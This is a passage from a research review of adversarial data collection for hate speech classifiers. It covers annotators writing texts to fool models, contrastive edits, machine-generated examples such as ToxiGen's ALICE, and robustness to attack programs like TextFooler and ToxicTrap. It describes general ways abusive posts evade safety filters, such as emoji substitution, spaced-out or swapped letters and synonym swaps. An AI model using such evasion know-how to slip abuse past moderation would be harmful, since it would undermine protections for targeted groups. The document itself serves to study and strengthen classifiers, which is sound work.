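The guidance changed every round. Ten of the annotators worked only in the final four weeks, so the late rounds included people with less practice. But Vidgen and colleagues argue that annotators became more skilled and their texts harder. If so, the falling rate at which they fooled the model understates its improvement. The rates for the last three rounds also include the contrastive examples, which annotators wrote without seeing the model's prediction. In *HATEMOJI*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) later counted only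 the original entries. Their figures imply a fourth-round rate of at least 25%, so the contrastive examples probably don't explain the overall fall.

The last classifier still had trouble with insinuation. In the fourth round, 44.5% of the animosity entries fooled it, compared with 18.3% of the threats.

The improvement also stopped between the third and fourth rounds (27.8% and 27.7%). The table gives macro F1 on fixed tests of each round's texts, which help show which data made the difference.

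| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Public datasets and round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Round 2 only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |

Training on the first round's texts didn't improve scores on the third and fourth rounds, and the score on the third round fell by 3 points. Training on the third round's texts didn't improve the score on that same round, although annotators had written those texts to fool the previous version of the classifier. On the other three tests, the last classifier scored only about a point higher than the previous one.

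Almost all the improvement on the later rounds came from the second round of data. A classifier trained only on those 8,000 texts, without the public datasets, did about as well on the third and fourth rounds as classifiers trained on far more data. The second round introduced both the list of weaknesses and the contrastive examples, and nobody tested the two separately. The annotators' instructions may have mattered more than trying to fool the model. Unlike Dinan and colleagues, Vidgen and colleagues had no comparison group that wrote under the same instructions without a classifier.

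Another problem with these scores is that many entries in the training set have a contrastive or nearly identical version in the official validation or test set. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) reported this overlap in *To Jev or Not?* and removed 14.7% of the training texts to prevent it. The overlap would not necessarily raise a classifier's score, because a contrastive version has the opposite label and could mislead a classifier that had memorized the original.

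### How much the HateCheck gain means

Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. Kiela and colleagues give 94% for the last, which fits the separate scores for hateful and harmless cases better. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) measured 77% for Perspective, the best of the four classifiers they tested in *HateCheck*.

The obvious objection is that the second round's guidance resembles HateCheck. Both drew on the same research literature, and two people worked on both papers. At least seven of HateCheck's 11 groups of harmless cases have a close counterpart in the guidance, including quoted hate, negated hate, harmless swearing and abuse of objects. Both also list hateful cases that use rhetorical questions, digits in place of letters, and spaces between letters. HateCheck's sentences mostly come from templates, and many have the same form as the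 templates that Vidgen and colleagues later banned.

Copying doesn't explain the result, because Vidgen and colleagues found only 21 identical sentences, even ignoring capitals and punctuation. Similarity is harder to rule out, but the scores of the intermediate classifiers help. The reported figures imply that the first classifier recognised less than 57% of HateCheck's hateful cases, while the second recognised 91%. The list can't have caused that improvement, because the second classifier was trained only on public data and first-round texts, which annotators wrote before they received the list.

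The list may have mattered a great deal for harmless cases. The second classifier labelled only 67% of them correctly, fewer than the first, so some of its gain on hateful cases probably came from flagging more text. The last classifier labelled 93% correctly, after annotators had begun writing the same kinds of harmless text that HateCheck contains. Training a classifier to fix known weaknesses is sensible, and Röttger and colleagues suggest it, but HateCheck is then a poor guide to how the classifier would handle other kinds of harmless text.

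The dataset is still useful for training small classifiers. Paschalides and colleagues trained DistilBERT on it and measured a macro F1 of 0.845 on HateCheck. Training on two collections of ordinary social media posts gave 0.273 and 0.334, below the 0.41 a program would get by flagging everything.

Large language models have since outscored such classifiers on both tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, given only a written definition of hate speech, scored 0.976 on HateCheck and 0.897 on the texts from the four rounds. DistilBERT scored 0.803 on the texts from the four rounds, even after training on them. Both test sets have been public for years, so GPT-6 Sol may have seen some of the texts in training.

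### Emoji as a diagnosed weakness

Kirk and colleagues reversed the order of work by first looking for a specific weakness and then asking annotators to exploit it. They started with a classifier trained on all four rounds of Vidgen and colleagues' data. It correctly classified 95.6% of the cases in HateCheck, which contains no tests for emoji.

HatemojiCheck is a separate suite of 3,930 short test cases, based on earlier research and a sample of tweets. Its cases replace a word with an emoji, add a hostile emoji to a neutral sentence, or add a friendly one to a hateful sentence. The classifier recognised 33% of the hateful cases when an emoji stood for the name of the targeted group, and 3% when emoji replaced a second word as well. It recognised almost all of the same sentences when they were written in words. These results illustrate Röttger and colleagues' warning that a good HateCheck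 score shows only the absence of the weaknesses HateCheck tests for.

Ten annotators spent three weeks writing texts to fool a classifier, which was retrained after each week. Every text had at least one emoji, and two other annotators checked it. Half of the final 5,912 entries were contrastive examples. At first, more than 60% of the original entries fooled the classifier. That rate fell by 24 percentage points after the first retraining and by only one more after the second.

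| Classifier | F1, emoji test | F1, earlier text-only tests | Accuracy, HatemojiCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before emoji training | 0.49 | 0.85 | 78% |
| After one round | 0.77 | 0.84 | 88% |
| After two rounds | 0.76 | 0.84 | 87% |
| After three rounds | 0.76 | 0.84 | 87% |

Essentially all of the gain came from one week's work, about 1,600 training texts repeated 100 times. The starting score of 0.49 probably understates the classifier's general ability, because annotators wrote a third of the emoji test entries either to fool that classifier or by editing texts written to fool it. The improvement is smaller but still substantial on HatemojiCheck, which doesn't have this problem because Kirk and colleagues wrote it without selecting cases by the classifier's errors.

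In the first week, the annotators often replaced group names or letters in slurs with emoji, and by the third they had moved on to irony and mockery. Training on these later texts made no visible difference to the scores. HatemojiCheck may be too simple to show an improvement, as its sentences are short and literal, but scores on the emoji test, which contains the annotators' own texts, didn't improve either. Kirk and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences of a point or two between rounds mean little.

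After the first round, the classifier was still right on only 45% of neutral sentences of the form "My new manager is [group]" and flagged the rest as hateful. These sentences contain no emoji, so the new training texts may not have addressed the problem directly.

It is also unclear how much writing texts to fool the classifier contributed to the improvement. Kirk and colleagues suspected that the classifier had seen few emoji in training, so almost any labelled texts with emoji might have helped. They didn't train a comparison classifier on emoji texts that annotators wrote without trying to fool a model. Their result does show that a small, targeted collection can fix a known weakness with almost no loss of performance on the earlier texts.

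### The annotators

DADC requires people to write abusive content as paid work. Vidgen and colleagues paid £16 an hour, roughly 50% above the local living wage, and also paid for training and meetings. Kirk and colleagues paid the same hourly rate, and £20 an hour to the expert who reviewed disputed entries. Dinan and colleagues don't report what they paid their crowdworkers.

In Vidgen and colleagues' later rounds, annotators also had to visit hateful forums for inspiration, under supervision. More than half of the annotators had been targets of online abuse. The team held daily meetings, and annotators could reach the experts at any time. Kirk and colleagues describe briefings, regular check-ins and access to mental health support. Neither paper reports whether these measures prevented harm.

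More recent work on red-teaming, in which people try to provoke AI systems into harmful behaviour, raises the same concern. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares the strain with that of content moderation and notes that testers may have to study hateful groups to imitate them. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that the adversarial role carries its own mental health risks, which employers should treat as a workplace safety issue. It looks for remedies in other professions that involve disturbing roles or material, such as acting and conflict photography. The comparison is reasonable, because an annotator who writes hate speech has to think like its author, while a moderator only has to recognise it. But an analogy doesn't establish how often annotators suffer harm or which protections work.

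Protecting annotators also limits how many a project can employ. Vidgen and colleagues say they kept their team small because of the effort needed to hire, train and look after people. Of their 20 annotators, 60% were British, 70% were white, 70% had a postgraduate degree and none was over 39. Such a group may not know the insults and coded phrases used elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues add that annotators can run out of ideas and start writing simpler or less realistic texts, so a fall in the rate at which they fool the classifier may partly reflect their fatigue.

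## Label-reversing edits, recycled text and machine-written examples

Writing new texts to fool a classifier is slow, so researchers have looked for faster ways to get hard examples. People can edit existing posts, or check text that a program has translated or picked out of newspapers. Language models can also write the examples, but a person or program then has to check the labels.

### Edits that reverse the label

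*Call me sexist, but* (Samory, Sen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates contrastive examples with the sentence "women are usually not as smart as men". Deleting "not" or replacing "smart" with "tall" makes it harmless.

Suppose that a logistic regression has learned to associate any comparison of women and men with sexism, and gives all three sentences a score of 0.9. Each text that contains a word contributes *p* − *y* to the derivative of the loss with respect to that word's weight. The word "women" appears in the original (score *p*, label 1) and in the edit without "not" (score *p*′, label 0), so its contributions from this pair add up to

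$$(p-1)+(p'-0)=p+p'-1$$

The result here is 0.8, and training lowers the weight of "women". The model must use what differs between the two sentences to classify both correctly.

From this pair alone, the model could wrongly learn that "not" is a sign of sexism. The edit with "tall" prevents that because it contains "not" and is harmless. Every word in the sexist sentence also appears in at least one of the edits, so the model has to use "not" and "smart" together.

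A perturbation keeps the label, so it affects the shared words differently. If someone misspells "smart" as "smrat", the sentence is still sexist, and the sum becomes (*p* − 1) + (*p*′ − 1). This is always negative, so training raises the weight of "women". The classifier learns to handle the typo, but it may rely even more on "women", which it should mostly ignore, unless the training data also include harmless posts about women.

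Writers can make contrastive edits without consulting a classifier. Samory and colleagues call their contrastive edits adversarial examples, but crowdworkers wrote them without a target model.

### Edited tweets about women and men

Samory and colleagues paid crowdworkers 20 cents for each edit that made a sexist message harmless but still coherent. The workers produced about 2,200 edits of 1,300 messages, most of them tweets. Raters judged that only 2.3% of the edits were still sexist, and the researchers discarded those.

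The edits then replaced half of the harmless training examples, so the training set kept its size and balance. One kind of test used ordinary messages, and a harder kind used edits for all of its harmless messages. A logistic regression trained without edits scored an F1 of about 0.90 on one collection of ordinary tweets and less than 0.70 on the harder version. Models trained with edits matched or beat those trained without them on the harder tests and did no worse on the ordinary ones.

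Some of the gain on edited text could come from classifiers learning the crowdworkers' writing habits, because their edits appeared in both the training and test data, always labelled harmless. The gain was smaller on statements from psychological questionnaires about sexism, which read quite differently from tweets. BERT's F1 on these statements rose from 0.60 to 0.63.

The logistic regression's word weights show a benefit and a problem. When the model was trained without edits, one of the five strongest signs of a harmless tweet was "Kat", the name of a television host who received many rude but non-sexist messages. With edits, more general words such as "kid" and "person" replaced "Kat" in the top five. But the weight of "girl" as a sign of sexism rose from 2.94 to 3.28 and that of "man" from 2.05 to 2.80, and "women" entered the top five. Crowdworkers had probably often replaced a gendered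 word with a neutral one, which is a quick way to make a sentence harmless. The gendered word is then the only difference between the two versions, so the model learns to treat the word itself as a sign of sexism.

### More false alarms

In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) measured how often this leads to false alarms. They trained BERT with and without contrastive examples, using Samory and colleagues' edits for sexism and Vidgen and colleagues' edits for hate speech. They tested the models on HateCheck and on tweets mentioning gender or an identity group, taken from other collections. Each cell shows the error rate without edits in the training data, then with them.

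| Test | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful or sexist texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Sexism, tweets | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck cases about women | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |

In three of the four tests, BERT missed less abuse but flagged more harmless text. On the tweets this was a net improvement, because misses fell by more than false alarms rose. On the HateCheck cases about women, the two changes cancelled out. Macro F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.53, but the classifier was no better at distinguishing sexist sentences from harmless ones, only more likely to flag both. The sexism comparison is also slightly uneven, since 44% of the training texts were sexist without the edits and 50% with them.

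The exception is hate speech on HateCheck, where both kinds of error fell sharply. Among the cases that only the model trained with edits got right, Sen and colleagues found positive statements about minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". More than half of the edits in the hate speech data changed a word that expresses feeling. Such an edit can leave the group's name in both the hateful and the non-hateful version, so the name is no longer useful evidence of hate.

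Sen and colleagues also trained some classifiers only on edits to identity or gender words and others only on more general edits, such as adding a negation. The classifiers trained on identity and gender edits produced the most false positives on HateCheck, for both hate speech and sexism. For hate speech, training on an equal mixture of the two types reduced the false positives without lowering F1. Anyone commissioning contrastive examples would therefore benefit from asking for several edits of each post, including some that keep the name of the group.

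### People and machines as editors

Language models are well suited to making edits and can produce thousands in an afternoon. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human edits with those made by ChatGPT, Google's Flan-T5 and Polyjuice, an older system built on GPT-2. They trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of data with each kind of edit, then tested it on HateCheck and several collections of posts from other sources.

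Human edits gave the best results for hate speech, followed by ChatGPT's. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best. Edits from Flan-T5 and Polyjuice were poor training data for both tasks.

The main reason was wrong labels. Sen and colleagues had assumed that every machine edit reversed the label, and then checked 100 edits from each program for each task. ChatGPT's edits failed to reverse the label in 14% of cases for sexism and 42% for hate speech. Across all three programs, the failure rates were 57% and 70%, which implies that the other two averaged about 79% and 84%. For example, Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which only reverses the stereotype.

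Sen and colleagues attribute these failures to edits that were too small. Flan-T5 and Polyjuice changed about two or three words per text, while people editing hate speech changed 6.7. But people editing sexist texts changed only 2.4 words on average, about as many as Flan-T5, so the choice of words evidently mattered more than the number changed.

ChatGPT had the opposite problem and changed too many words, 12 per text for sexism and 15 for hate speech. It turned "I do not like female engineering teachers" into "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers." The new label is right, but the more words differ within a pair, the more ways a classifier has to tell the two versions apart without learning about sexism. Sen and colleagues found that ChatGPT's hate speech edits were easier for a classifier to learn than human ones, and suspect that they were too easy to be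 of much use. ChatGPT also tended to delete group names, the kind of edit that had produced false alarms in the 2022 experiments.

ChatGPT's second place is quite respectable, given that the comparison somewhat favours people. Earlier researchers had checked the human edits and removed invalid ones, but nobody had checked the machine edits used in training. About half of the hate speech training data consisted of edits, so ChatGPT's failure rate would mean that roughly a fifth of all the labels were wrong.

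The programs are also several generations old. In *iFlip* (2026), a language model revises its edits in response to feedback. This nearly doubled how often the edits changed the label, compared with asking a model once, on film reviews, news topics and a logical inference task. *iFlip* did not test hate speech, which may be harder, since ChatGPT failed three times as often on hate speech as on sexism.

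### Recycled text in a German dataset

Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, combined contrastive edits with two ways of reusing existing text. Their dataset, GAHD, contains 10,996 German examples from four rounds of DADC, each using a different source of text. They had first trained the target model, a German transformer with 335 million parameters, on posts and comments from the web.

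In the first round, seven annotators wrote whatever they thought would fool the classifier, and 41% of their texts succeeded. In the second, the researchers used Google Translate to translate Vidgen and colleagues' English examples into German, then ran the retrained classifier on the translations. If the classifier's label differed from the original English label, an annotator checked whether the German text made sense and whether the original label fit it. Annotators could also write new texts inspired by what they read, but they added only 138.

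The third round used a million sentences from German newspapers. Newspapers rarely print hate speech, so almost any sentence the classifier flags is a false positive. It flagged 8,056, or about one in 125. Annotators checked 3,227 of these, starting with the highest-confidence predictions, and found only 48 hateful.

In the fourth round, annotators made contrastive edits to earlier examples that the classifier had misclassified or classified with low confidence. The edits didn't have to cause an error, but 38% did.

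Training on all four rounds raised macro F1 by 18 to 20 points on both the GAHD test set and the German version of HateCheck. The starting score of 0.62 on GAHD is probably too low to be a fair baseline, since about two thirds of the dataset is recycled text that Goldzycher and colleagues kept because the target model had misclassified it. HateCheck doesn't have this flaw, and the gain there was about as large.

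The rounds differ in size, so Goldzycher and colleagues also compared them by adding 800 random examples from each to the web data, with ten random seeds. Accuracy on HateCheck was 76.8% before they added any GAHD examples.

| Source of the 800 examples | Size of the full round | Share hateful | Change in HateCheck accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 2,175 | 46% | +2.8 points |
| Translated English examples | 4,134 | 74% | +1.2 points |
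| Newspaper sentences | 3,227 | 1.5% | −2.1 points |
| Contrastive edits | 1,460 | 39% | +1.3 points |
| All four, mixed | 10,996 | 42% | +9.8 points |

The examples that people wrote or edited improved macro F1 more than the recycled ones did. The translated examples improved accuracy almost as much as the edits did, but a classifier can raise its accuracy on HateCheck by flagging more text.

The translated examples had exactly that effect. Nearly all of them were errors of the target model, and about three quarters were hateful texts that it had missed. Suppose that it gave each missed hateful text a score of 0.2 and each wrongly flagged harmless one 0.8 (invented figures). In a logistic regression, the derivative of the loss with respect to the constant *b*, averaged over 74 hateful and 26 harmless texts, is

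$$\frac{74\times(0.2-1)+26\times(0.8-0)}{100}\approx-0.38$$

Training therefore raises *b*, which raises the score of every text, including harmless ones. The newspaper sentences are nearly all harmless texts with high scores, so training on them lowers *b*. The effect is weaker when 800 such examples are added to a much larger training set, but the HateCheck results fit this pattern. The translations improved accuracy on hateful cases but reduced it on harmless ones, and the newspaper sentences did the reverse.

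These two tendencies largely cancel out in a mixture, but balance can't fully explain the mixture's success. The freely written examples were about as balanced, yet they improved the classifier by only 2.8 points, compared with 9.8 for the mixture. Variety also seems to matter, perhaps because each source exposes errors that the others miss. The 800 mixed examples produced four fifths of the 12.2-point gain that the classifier got from the entire GAHD training set of 7,701.

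This is encouraging for projects with little money, since checking a translated or newspaper sentence takes less effort than inventing one. Translation does, however, require an adversarial dataset in another language. Goldzycher and colleagues also tested language models on GAHD. GPT-4 reached a macro F1 of 0.83, just above the retrained classifier's 0.82, but these scores are from 2024 and are a poor guide to current models.

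### Steering a language model with a classifier

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to produce *ToxiGen*, a dataset of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. They gave the model five example sentences about a group, either all toxic or all harmless, and it added a sixth in the same style. They gave the new sentence the same label as the examples. Fewer than 2% of the statements contain profanity or slurs, so a filter that looks for offensive words would miss nearly all the toxic ones.

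Some of the texts come from a method called ALICE, in which a classifier influences GPT-3's choice of words. The classifier was HateBERT, a version of BERT with additional training on abusive text. For each possible next word *w*, ALICE computes

$$\lambda_L\log p_{\text{LM}}(w\mid\text{text so far})+\lambda_C\log p_{\text{CLF}}(\text{wrong label}\mid\text{text so far},w)$$

The first term is high if GPT-3 assigns the word a high probability, which keeps the sentence fluent and close to the examples. The second is high if the word makes the classifier more likely to choose the wrong label, which is "harmless" after toxic examples and "toxic" after harmless ones. Hartvigsen and colleagues set both weights to 0.5.

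Suppose that GPT-3 has begun a hostile sentence with "People from that town are" and the next word could be "idiots" or "hardly". In this example, with invented numbers, GPT-3 gives the two words probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, and the classifier's probability of "harmless" is 0.05 after "idiots" and 0.60 after "hardly". The scores are −2.10 and −1.41, so ALICE ranks "hardly" higher, and the sentence is likely to continue as an insinuation. ALICE keeps the ten best unfinished sentences at each step, so a sentence with a lower score early on can still finish with the highest.

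Unlike an attack program, ALICE doesn't need an existing post to alter. It also produced examples that were harder for HateBERT, which missed 59% of the toxic texts written with ALICE and 27% of those written without it, in a sample of almost 9,000 texts with human labels. But only 14,174 of the texts in ToxiGen, about 5%, were written with ALICE, and the rest are ordinary GPT-3 output.

Many of the toxic labels are doubtful. In the same sample, annotators judged 67% of ALICE's texts from toxic examples to be toxic, compared with 58% of ordinary output from such examples. But in a smaller test that used the same examples for both methods, the figures were 40% for ALICE and 68% for ordinary output. Steering towards "harmless" can evidently make the text harmless in fact, much as an attack program can replace an insult with a compliment. The harmless labels were right at least 90% of the time.

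(The paper's abstract has a much better figure, according to which annotators labelled 94.5% of toxic examples as hate speech. As the details make clear, this is a share of the texts that annotators had already judged to be toxic, so it says nothing about how often the examples given to GPT-3 produced the intended label.)

If the larger sample is representative, about two in five of the texts labelled toxic are not clearly toxic. Most of them still mention a minority, so training on them could make a classifier flag such mentions, the problem ToxiGen was meant to correct. Training on the data was still useful. The table gives HateBERT's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The two middle columns use equal amounts of training text, and the last column combines both sets.

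| Test | No ToxiGen data | ALICE texts | Ordinary GPT-3 texts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames (social media posts) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Latent Hatred | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Texts from Vidgen and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| ToxiGen, labels checked by people | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

On the three human-written collections, training on ALICE texts, which are aimed at the classifier's weaknesses, was no better overall than training on ordinary machine-written texts. A RoBERTa classifier did better with ALICE texts, but only by one to three points. Combining the two kinds helped more, but it also doubled the amount of training data, so the extra gain may come from quantity. ALICE's clearest advantage was on ToxiGen itself, where the test set also contains ALICE texts.

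### Generators trained against the classifier

ALICE leaves GPT-3 unchanged. More recent projects also train the language model that generates the examples, so that it gets better at finding the classifier's weaknesses while the classifier learns from its output. Most of these projects address moderation in general, with hate speech as one of several categories.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, start with texts that people have labelled safe or unsafe. A generator writes several new versions of each text, possibly in another language, and every version inherits the original's label. The researchers add the versions that the classifier mislabels to the training data, then train a fresh copy of the classifier on the enlarged set. They also train the generator on pairs of texts to prefer the kind the classifier mislabels over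 the kind it labels correctly.

In mathematical form, this is close to the worst-case formula from image recognition:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

The classifier has parameters θ, and the generator, with parameters φ, writes the texts *x̃*. The last term replaces the fixed set of permitted changes. The generator can write anything, but this term penalizes it for moving away from its original behaviour, *p*ref, towards text it would not normally have produced, and β sets the size of the penalty.

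Deng and colleagues show that the generator's best response is to multiply each text's original probability by a factor that grows with the classifier's loss. With β = 1, that factor is one divided by the probability that the classifier gives to the inherited label, so it is nine times as large for a text where this probability is 0.1 as for one where it is 0.9. With β = 0.5, it is 81 times as large.

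The same formula shows why label errors are dangerous. If the generator turns an insult into something harmless, a good classifier might give the inherited label "unsafe" a probability of 0.01. With β = 1, the factor is 100, so the generator gains more from spoiling the label than from writing a clever insult. Deng and colleagues use separate instructions for safe and unsafe texts to preserve the labels, and add data filtering and self-judgment to keep training stable. They also prove that the two models converge to an equilibrium in which neither could do better by changing alone. But the proof assumes that the generator preserves labels and that both models can produce any probability distribution, so it doesn't guarantee that real training will converge.

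Their classifier has 0.5 billion parameters. They report that it outperformed larger safety classifiers by nearly 10% on English benchmarks while running 4.5 times as fast, and beat classifiers of similar size by more than 20% on average across four languages. These comparisons are between complete systems with different base models and training data, so they don't measure how much the contest between generator and classifier contributed.

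*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) also rewards a generator for difficult examples, after several rounds of curating the initial machine-written data, and reports that small classifiers can match or surpass larger ones at moderation. *CHILLGuard* (2026), a classifier for Chinese text, was trained in three such iterations. Its generator scores the quality of each text it writes from 1 to 5, and this score helps to determine the example's difficulty rating. This is a sensible precaution against rewarding nonsense, but a model that writes a mislabelled text may well fail to detect the error when grading it.

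A simpler approach is to describe the classifier's weakness to the language model. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026) does this for chat messages from the game World of Tanks. The language model receives the definition of a category, some real messages and the name of another category that the classifier often confuses with the first. It might, for example, be asked to write identity-based harassment that a classifier could mistake for ordinary insults. The method doesn't test whether each generated message fools the classifier, so it falls somewhere between augmentation and adversarial training.

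Language models also tend to write too neatly. *ToxiGAN* (2026) notes that standard language models turn fragmentary, unpunctuated toxic posts into grammatical but weaker sentences. Its own generator, which trains adversarially with guidance from a language model, stays closer to the rough original. The printed comparison uses only one post, but the observation is plausible. It suggests that machine-written examples are better for teaching classifiers to recognize insinuation than for teaching them the spelling and syntax of real abuse.

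### Many voices and no target model

The best-documented recent gains on hate speech come from data that was not written to fool a particular classifier. For *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prompted eight language models to write short monologues about 34 identity groups in the voices of 2,285 invented characters. They based some characters on people who had written hateful posts on the forum 4chan and took the rest from a general collection. The characters had to express either positive or negative views, so the data includes harmless texts about every group as well as hateful ones.

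The researchers had 791,283 texts after removing refusals. Generating them took about $120 in fees and 40 hours on a graphics processor. This was far less than human writers would have cost, though labelling was an extra expense. Six automated judges classified each text, and the 14% that at least four judges classified as hate speech received that label. For training, the researchers selected 67,452 texts, half of them hateful, with roughly equal numbers for each group.

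The automated labels are fairly good. Three people rated each of 400 texts, and their majority verdict matched the automated label 87% of the time. The match rate was 98% when all three agreed. It works out to only about 61% on the 119 texts that divided the raters, but no labelling method could do very well on those.

Training on the data raised the average F1 of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, from 70.7% to 78.4% on four outside benchmarks. These ordinary machine-written texts also helped the RoBERTa classifier from the four rounds of Vidgen and colleagues, which had already been trained on thousands of texts that people wrote to fool it. Its average score was 78.1% after the new training, compared with about 75% before, a figure calculated from its separate scores. For groups on which detection was weak, training on all 34 groups worked better than training on that group alone.

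The voting procedure limits what a classifier can learn from the data. If three of the six judges miss a hateful text, it is labelled harmless, so the most deceptive examples either get lost among the harmless texts or train the classifier to give the wrong answer. Four of the judges are versions of models that wrote some of the texts, and may share their blind spots. In DADC, by contrast, people decide the label, so a text that every existing classifier misses can still enter the training data as hate speech.

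## Robustness to attacks not seen in training

Training on hard examples generally helps a classifier with more examples of the same kind, whichever method produced them. But people trying to get past a filter can disguise their posts in ways the training data doesn't cover. They may alter posts with a different program, or misspell insults when most of the training examples were spelled correctly. Other posts are hard to classify even though their writers weren't trying to evade the filter. A classifier that handles one of these cases may still fail on another, and the evidence on each comes from different experiments.

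### A different attack program

Bespalov and colleagues tested whether training a classifier on several attacks protects it against an attack not used in training. They adapted five published attacks (DeepWordBug, TextBugger, A2T, PWWS and TextFooler) to search for altered versions of toxic tweets that the classifier would label harmless. They ran all five on the classifier, added the altered tweets to its training data and trained it further. Then they attacked it with ToxicTrap, which they had not used to generate training data. The table gives ToxicTrap's success rate for two ways of ranking the words in a tweet.

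| Training | Words ranked by hiding them | Words ranked by deleting them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tweets only | 72.2% | 71.5% |
| With ToxicTrap's own attacks | 11.2% | 22.0% |
| With the five other attacks | 6.1% | 8.3% |

These are renewed attacks, and the drop from 72.2% to 6.1% is very large. Surprisingly, the classifier resisted ToxicTrap better after training on other attacks than after training on ToxicTrap itself. If ToxicTrap had really been unfamiliar, one would expect training on it directly to help more.

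The test measures robustness to something new only as far as the test attack can make changes that none of the five training attacks can. The test attack, ToxicTrap, takes its synonyms from a word's 20 nearest neighbours in a particular collection of word embeddings. Of the training attacks, A2T uses 20 neighbours from the same collection, TextFooler 50 and TextBugger five. ToxicTrap can also insert a letter, delete one, swap two adjacent letters or substitute a lookalike character, and TextBugger can make all four of these changes. So at least one training attack could make almost any change that ToxicTrap can make to a single word. Only the combinations of changes within a tweet are likely to be new.

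All six programs also rank the words by importance and change them one at a time, so they probably concentrate on the same words. Bespalov and colleagues suggest that shared patterns may explain their result.

The quantity of training data may matter too. Each attack could add altered tweets up to a fixed share of the original training set, so five attacks could add up to five times as many as one. A comparison with equal numbers of altered tweets would show whether variety or quantity helped more, but Bespalov and colleagues don't report one. They also report the multi-attack result only for tweets, where training on ToxicTrap alone had already worked well. It is unknown whether more kinds of attack would have helped on the Jigsaw comments, where most attacks still succeeded after retraining.

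A stricter test would train a classifier only on misspellings and attack it only with synonyms, or the reverse. The training would probably offer little protection, because misspellings break a word into fragments and synonyms don't. Le and colleagues came closer to such a test when they trained BERT on spellings collected from real users. This training protected it much less when the attacker could also use TextBugger's invented changes.

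### From written examples to altered spelling

The German dataset GAHD can be used to test whether examples that people wrote or checked also help with disguised spelling. Goldzycher and colleagues broke down their classifier's accuracy by HateCheck group. The table gives its accuracy before training on GAHD and the change in percentage points afterwards. The four middle columns each show the change after adding 800 examples from one round, and the last shows the change after adding the whole training set.

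| HateCheck group | Before | Free writing | Translated examples | Newspaper sentences | Contrastive edits | All of GAHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, letters separated by spaces | 47.7% | −15.5 | +40.0 | −20.0 | −18.7 | +22.6 |
| Hateful, neighbouring letters swapped | 96.4% | −9.3 | +3.6 | −19.3 | −16.4 | −14.3 |
| Hateful, letters missing | 90.7% | −2.9 | +7.1 | −8.6 | −5.7 | +3.6 |
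| Hateful, spaces between words missing | 88.4% | −1.3 | +7.1 | −9.0 | −3.2 | +3.9 |
| Hateful, digits for letters | 89.7% | −12.3 | +7.1 | −15.5 | −9.0 | +3.2 |
| Harmless, neutral mention of a group | 35.7% | +46.4 | −31.4 | +45.0 | +57.9 | +58.6 |
| Harmless, positive mention of a group | 24.3% | +29.0 | −23.3 | +34.3 | +57.1 | +52.9 |

After training on all of GAHD, the classifier was much better at recognising hate with spaced-out letters but clearly worse with swapped letters. It improved by 3 to 4 points on the other three spelling groups. Training on human-written examples evidently doesn't protect against every kind of misspelling.

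In the columns for single rounds, training on the mostly hateful translated examples improved results on all five spelling groups. Training on the other three sources, which contain more harmless text, made all five worse. These differences seem to have little to do with spelling. Every HateCheck case with altered spelling is hateful, so a classifier can do better on them just by flagging more text as hateful.

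The translated examples seem to have worked in this way. They removed 76% of the errors on spaced-out letters, but also 92% of the errors on implicit insults with ordinary spelling. The classifier's accuracy fell to about 4% on neutral mentions of a group and 1% on positive ones, because it was flagging almost any sentence that named a minority, regardless of spelling.

This explanation does not work for the full dataset. Averaged over the groups, accuracy rose by 31 points on harmless cases and by 2 points on hateful ones, so the classifier had become better at telling them apart. It improved on spaced-out letters even though it flagged far less text overall. It may have learned to read such text, or it may have learned that spaced-out letters are themselves a sign of hate. HateCheck can't show which, because it has no harmless sentences with altered spelling.

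The spaced-out letters may not have been new to the classifier either. The translated examples came from Vidgen and colleagues, whose annotators had instructions to space out letters, though it is unclear how many of these spellings Google Translate preserved. Goldzycher and colleagues did find respelled group names among the GAHD texts that both Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service misclassified.

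The loss on swapped letters is harder to explain, partly because accuracy on hate with missing letters rose slightly. Accuracy on correctly spelled explicit hate changed by no more than 5 points, so the classifier had not just become less likely to flag text. Before training on GAHD, it wrongly flagged 64% of neutral sentences about a group, so it could often catch a misspelled insult from the group's name alone. Training may have made the name insufficient, so that the classifier had to recognise the insult too, but that should also have lowered accuracy on missing letters.

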